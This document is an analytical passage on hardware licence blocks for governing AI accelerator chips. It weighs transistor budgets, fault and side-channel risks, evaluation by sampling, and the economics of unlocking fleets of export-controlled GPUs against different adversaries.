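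Licensing every block separately also creates a lot of traffic. With 10,000 blocks, the challenges come to 160 kilobytes per chip, above Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes, which would cover roughly 600 blocks. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need a billion signatures at each renewal, or about 11,600 a second if it renewed its licences daily. The amount of data is manageable, but operators of isolated data centres may object to sending out random-looking numbers that could conceal stolen information.

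### Is 40,000 transistors enough?

Petrie bases the size of a block on a published circuit for elliptic-curve cryptography with just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator needs only about 70 transistors. For an Nvidia H100 with 80 billion transistors, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

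Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the budget for each block "appears tight" once designers add protection against side channels and faults. Ansari bases this on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where such protection takes up area, power and design effort.

The budget looks too small even without those protections. *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, the source of Petrie's figure, describes a circuit with 8,958 gates for 163-bit keys. It reports the time for a point multiplication, the main step in checking a signature, but not for a complete check. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes circuits that do the complete check with 191-bit and 192-bit keys. These circuits use 15,747 to 16,618 gates, or about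 63,000 to 66,000 transistors. The 256-bit keys in common use today would need more gates.

The side-channel part of Ansari's objection mostly doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, because the block checks signatures with a public key and stores no secret that an attacker could recover from its power use or emissions. The side-channel objection does apply to an alternative block that Petrie suggests in case someone breaks the public-key method, because that block shares a secret AES key with the authoriser.

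Petrie's figure for the alternative block is also wrong. Petrie gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process, but fewer than 30 gates fit in that area. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed 2,400 gates for a very compact AES circuit with no protection. A circuit with basic side-channel protection takes about 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors, which would still fit Petrie's budget, although the longer keys Petrie proposes would require more. It would not stop every attack, since Moradi and colleagues found that their own protected version remained vulnerable to some sophisticated ones.

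Fault protection is a bigger concern for the main design, because a fault could make a block accept a false licence. If 256-bit keys, a glitch detector and duplicate counters raised each block to 150,000 transistors, ten thousand blocks would take up 1.9% of an H100, 0.7% of a Blackwell or 0.4% of a Rubin. Ansari is therefore right that the blocks are too small, but the chip has room for larger ones. The engineering may cost more than the area, because designers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip or causing faults that lock out legitimate users.

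There seems to be no published reply to Ansari and no prototype of Petrie's design. *WADJET* (2026) addresses the related task of authorising whole jobs on accelerators built with programmable chips. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated circuits that could slow down an Nvidia A100. Restricting parts of its cache to an eighth of their normal performance or capacity slowed some language-model calculations by up to 80%, using fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells. Licence blocks could control circuits like these, so that an expired licence would slow the chip instead of corrupting its results. But Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip, so their simulations do not test tamper resistance.

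### Can one block stand for all?

A laboratory could attack a single block in the usual way, but the smartcard table would barely reflect the benefit of having thousands. If an attacker needed an hour to disable each block and had to disable 5,000, the work would take 208 days instead of an hour, which adds 7 exploitation points for time. At ten hours per block, it would take 5.7 years, and an evaluator could call the attack not practical. The rating would depend heavily on how long each block takes and how many the attacker must disable.

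Petrie is inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker must unlock, referring in one place to every block and in another to the majority. The number depends on how well the chip works with some of its blocks still locked. Nvidia already sells GPUs with some of their computing units switched off, so an owner might be satisfied with a partly unlocked chip. The developer could measure a partly locked chip's performance without any attack by locking different numbers of blocks and timing a training job.

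Testing a random selection of blocks would reveal weaknesses that vary with position, such as a poor power connection. If a laboratory tested 300 blocks and found no weak ones, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the blocks were weak, or about 100 out of 10,000. That would be enough for a design that fails only when an attacker defeats thousands of blocks.

Sampling wouldn't help with a path through the chip that has no block on it, because one such path might be enough to bypass the licence checks. Petrie proposes auditing the full layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for data and calculation. A layout audit can't detect changes made in the factory, so Petrie also proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

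The most serious risk is a weakness that all the blocks share. Ten thousand copies of a circuit with a logical flaw offer no more protection than one copy. The authoriser's signing key is a similar risk, because anyone who stole it could issue valid licences without tampering with a chip. Petrie would divide control of the key among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips.

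Blocks may also fail together under a voltage disturbance, because they share a power supply. AMD's secure processor gave way in roughly 0.2% of attempts at about three seconds each. If identical blocks all reacted in the same way, a whole chip might give way just as often, after an average of 25 minutes. If each block failed independently and an attacker had to work through 5,000 of them in turn, the average would be

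5,000 × 3 / 0.002 = 7.5 million seconds

or 87 days, and the attacker would have to start again after every loss of power. An evaluator would need to find out which case was closer to the truth. Petrie would make the blocks less alike by randomising the timing of their checks and using several layouts and cryptographic methods. The laboratory would then have to test each type of block separately.

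Open samples would have to show which blocks had accepted a licence and let the evaluator lock or unlock chosen blocks. The laboratory would also need valid licences, which the developer could sign on request instead of making special chips with a different built-in key. Programmable chips would be enough for finding logical flaws, but fault tests would need a test chip made with the accelerator's own manufacturing process. The product would have to leave out all the extra controls, since they would give an owner an easy way to unlock it.

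### The cost of unlocking a fleet

The smartcard score covers the first successful attack and one repetition. A governance regime needs to know what it costs to unlock thousands of chips, because Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. If an attacker unlocks *n* chips, the profit is

*n* × (*U* − (*L* + *w*) / *p*) − *F*

where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *L* is the price of a locked chip, *w* is the cost of working on each one, *p* is the share that survive, and *U* is the value of an unlocked chip. The development cost matters less as the fleet grows. If the cost per working chip exceeds *U*, a larger fleet only increases the loss.

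Chinese asking prices for Nvidia B300 servers give some idea of *U*. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. These servers typically hold eight GPUs, so each GPU and its share of the server would sell for up to $425,000, compared with roughly $75,000 in the United States.

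The example below uses $75,000 for a locked chip and $150,000 for an unlocked one, because a large supply of unlocked chips would push the street price down. The attack costs and survival rates are invented.

| | Hard to develop, easy to repeat | Easier to develop, hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Smartcard score | 22 + 9 = 31 (High) | 11 + 14 = 25 (Moderate) |
| Development cost | $50 million | $1 million |
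| Work on each chip | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Chips that survive | 95% | 40% |
| Cost per working unlocked chip | $84,000 | $212,500 |
| Result for 300 chips | $30 million loss | $20 million loss |
| Result for 10,000 chips | $608 million profit | $626 million loss |

Developing the attack with the High score takes several experts, several bespoke machines and more than four months. A proficient technician can then repeat it within a day on specialised equipment. The attack becomes profitable at about 760 chips, and 28 workbenches running around the clock could unlock 10,000 chips in a year. A chip that met the AVA_VAN.5 threshold could therefore still be well worth unlocking.

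One expert with a specialised bench can develop the attack rated Moderate in less than a month, so a smartcard with this weakness would fail at AVA_VAN.5. But each repetition takes an expert up to a month and ruins more than half the chips, so the attacker loses money on every chip.

If unlocked chips sold for $425,000 instead, the High-scoring attack would break even after 147 chips and the Moderate one after five. At that price, an attack costing $5,000 per chip would be profitable unless it ruined more than about 81% of the chips. Export controls raise the street price, so stricter controls also require chips that are more resistant to tampering.

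Fleets of this size are realistic. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after a new American rule. The main adversary Petrie considers is a covert project with $1 billion. If it spent $750 million on 10,000 locked chips, it would have $25,000 per chip left to develop the attack and unlock the chips.

Petrie's design could make each chip very expensive to unlock if an attacker had to edit the blocks individually. If each of 5,000 edits had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the share of chips that survived would be

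0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Each working chip would then cost about $11 million in ruined chips. If 99.99% of edits succeeded, however, 61% of the chips would survive. A laboratory would need several thousand test edits to tell those two rates apart, which is a lot for a normal evaluation. The time the edits take may be a more dependable obstacle. At ten minutes per edit and $200 an hour for the ion beam machine, the work would cost about $167,000 per chip even if no chips were ruined.

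### Three kinds of adversary

Ansari argues that the protection a chip needs depends on who is attacking it, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Adversary | Likely methods | What the protection should do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded non-state groups | Side-channel and fault attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
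| States with failure-analysis laboratories | Circuit editing, full reverse engineering, backdoors added during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

For companies and non-state groups, the test is the same as in the fleet calculation. Ansari considers editing thousands of chips one by one economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor in a whole production run. This argument is persuasive for attacks that need physical work on every chip, but a state's laboratory could also study a few chips to find a logical flaw it can exploit on all of them.

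Ansari therefore thinks governance hardware needs tamper evidence rather than absolute resistance, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. Inspectors might cut open sample chips or look for gaps in a chip registry. In the High-scoring example, 10,000 unlocked chips are worth $1.5 billion and bring a profit of $608 million. If inspectors confiscated the chips whenever they detected the attack, a detection chance of about 41% would reduce the expected profit to zero. A state that wants the computing power for military reasons might accept that risk, and inspectors would still need access to the chips.

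Ansari favours enclosed designs for international verification, partly because Petrie's blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. The two approaches could work together, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible defences. Ansari says embedded off-switches still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Counting from April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and spring 2034.

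Petrie's blocks would also need changes to provide tamper evidence. Cutting or rewiring a circuit leaves marks that a microscope can find, but a voltage disturbance may leave none. Because the blocks lose their usage allowance when the power goes off, a glitch detector that only resets the allowance would leave no evidence for inspectors. It would also have to record each alarm in memory that the owner cannot erase.
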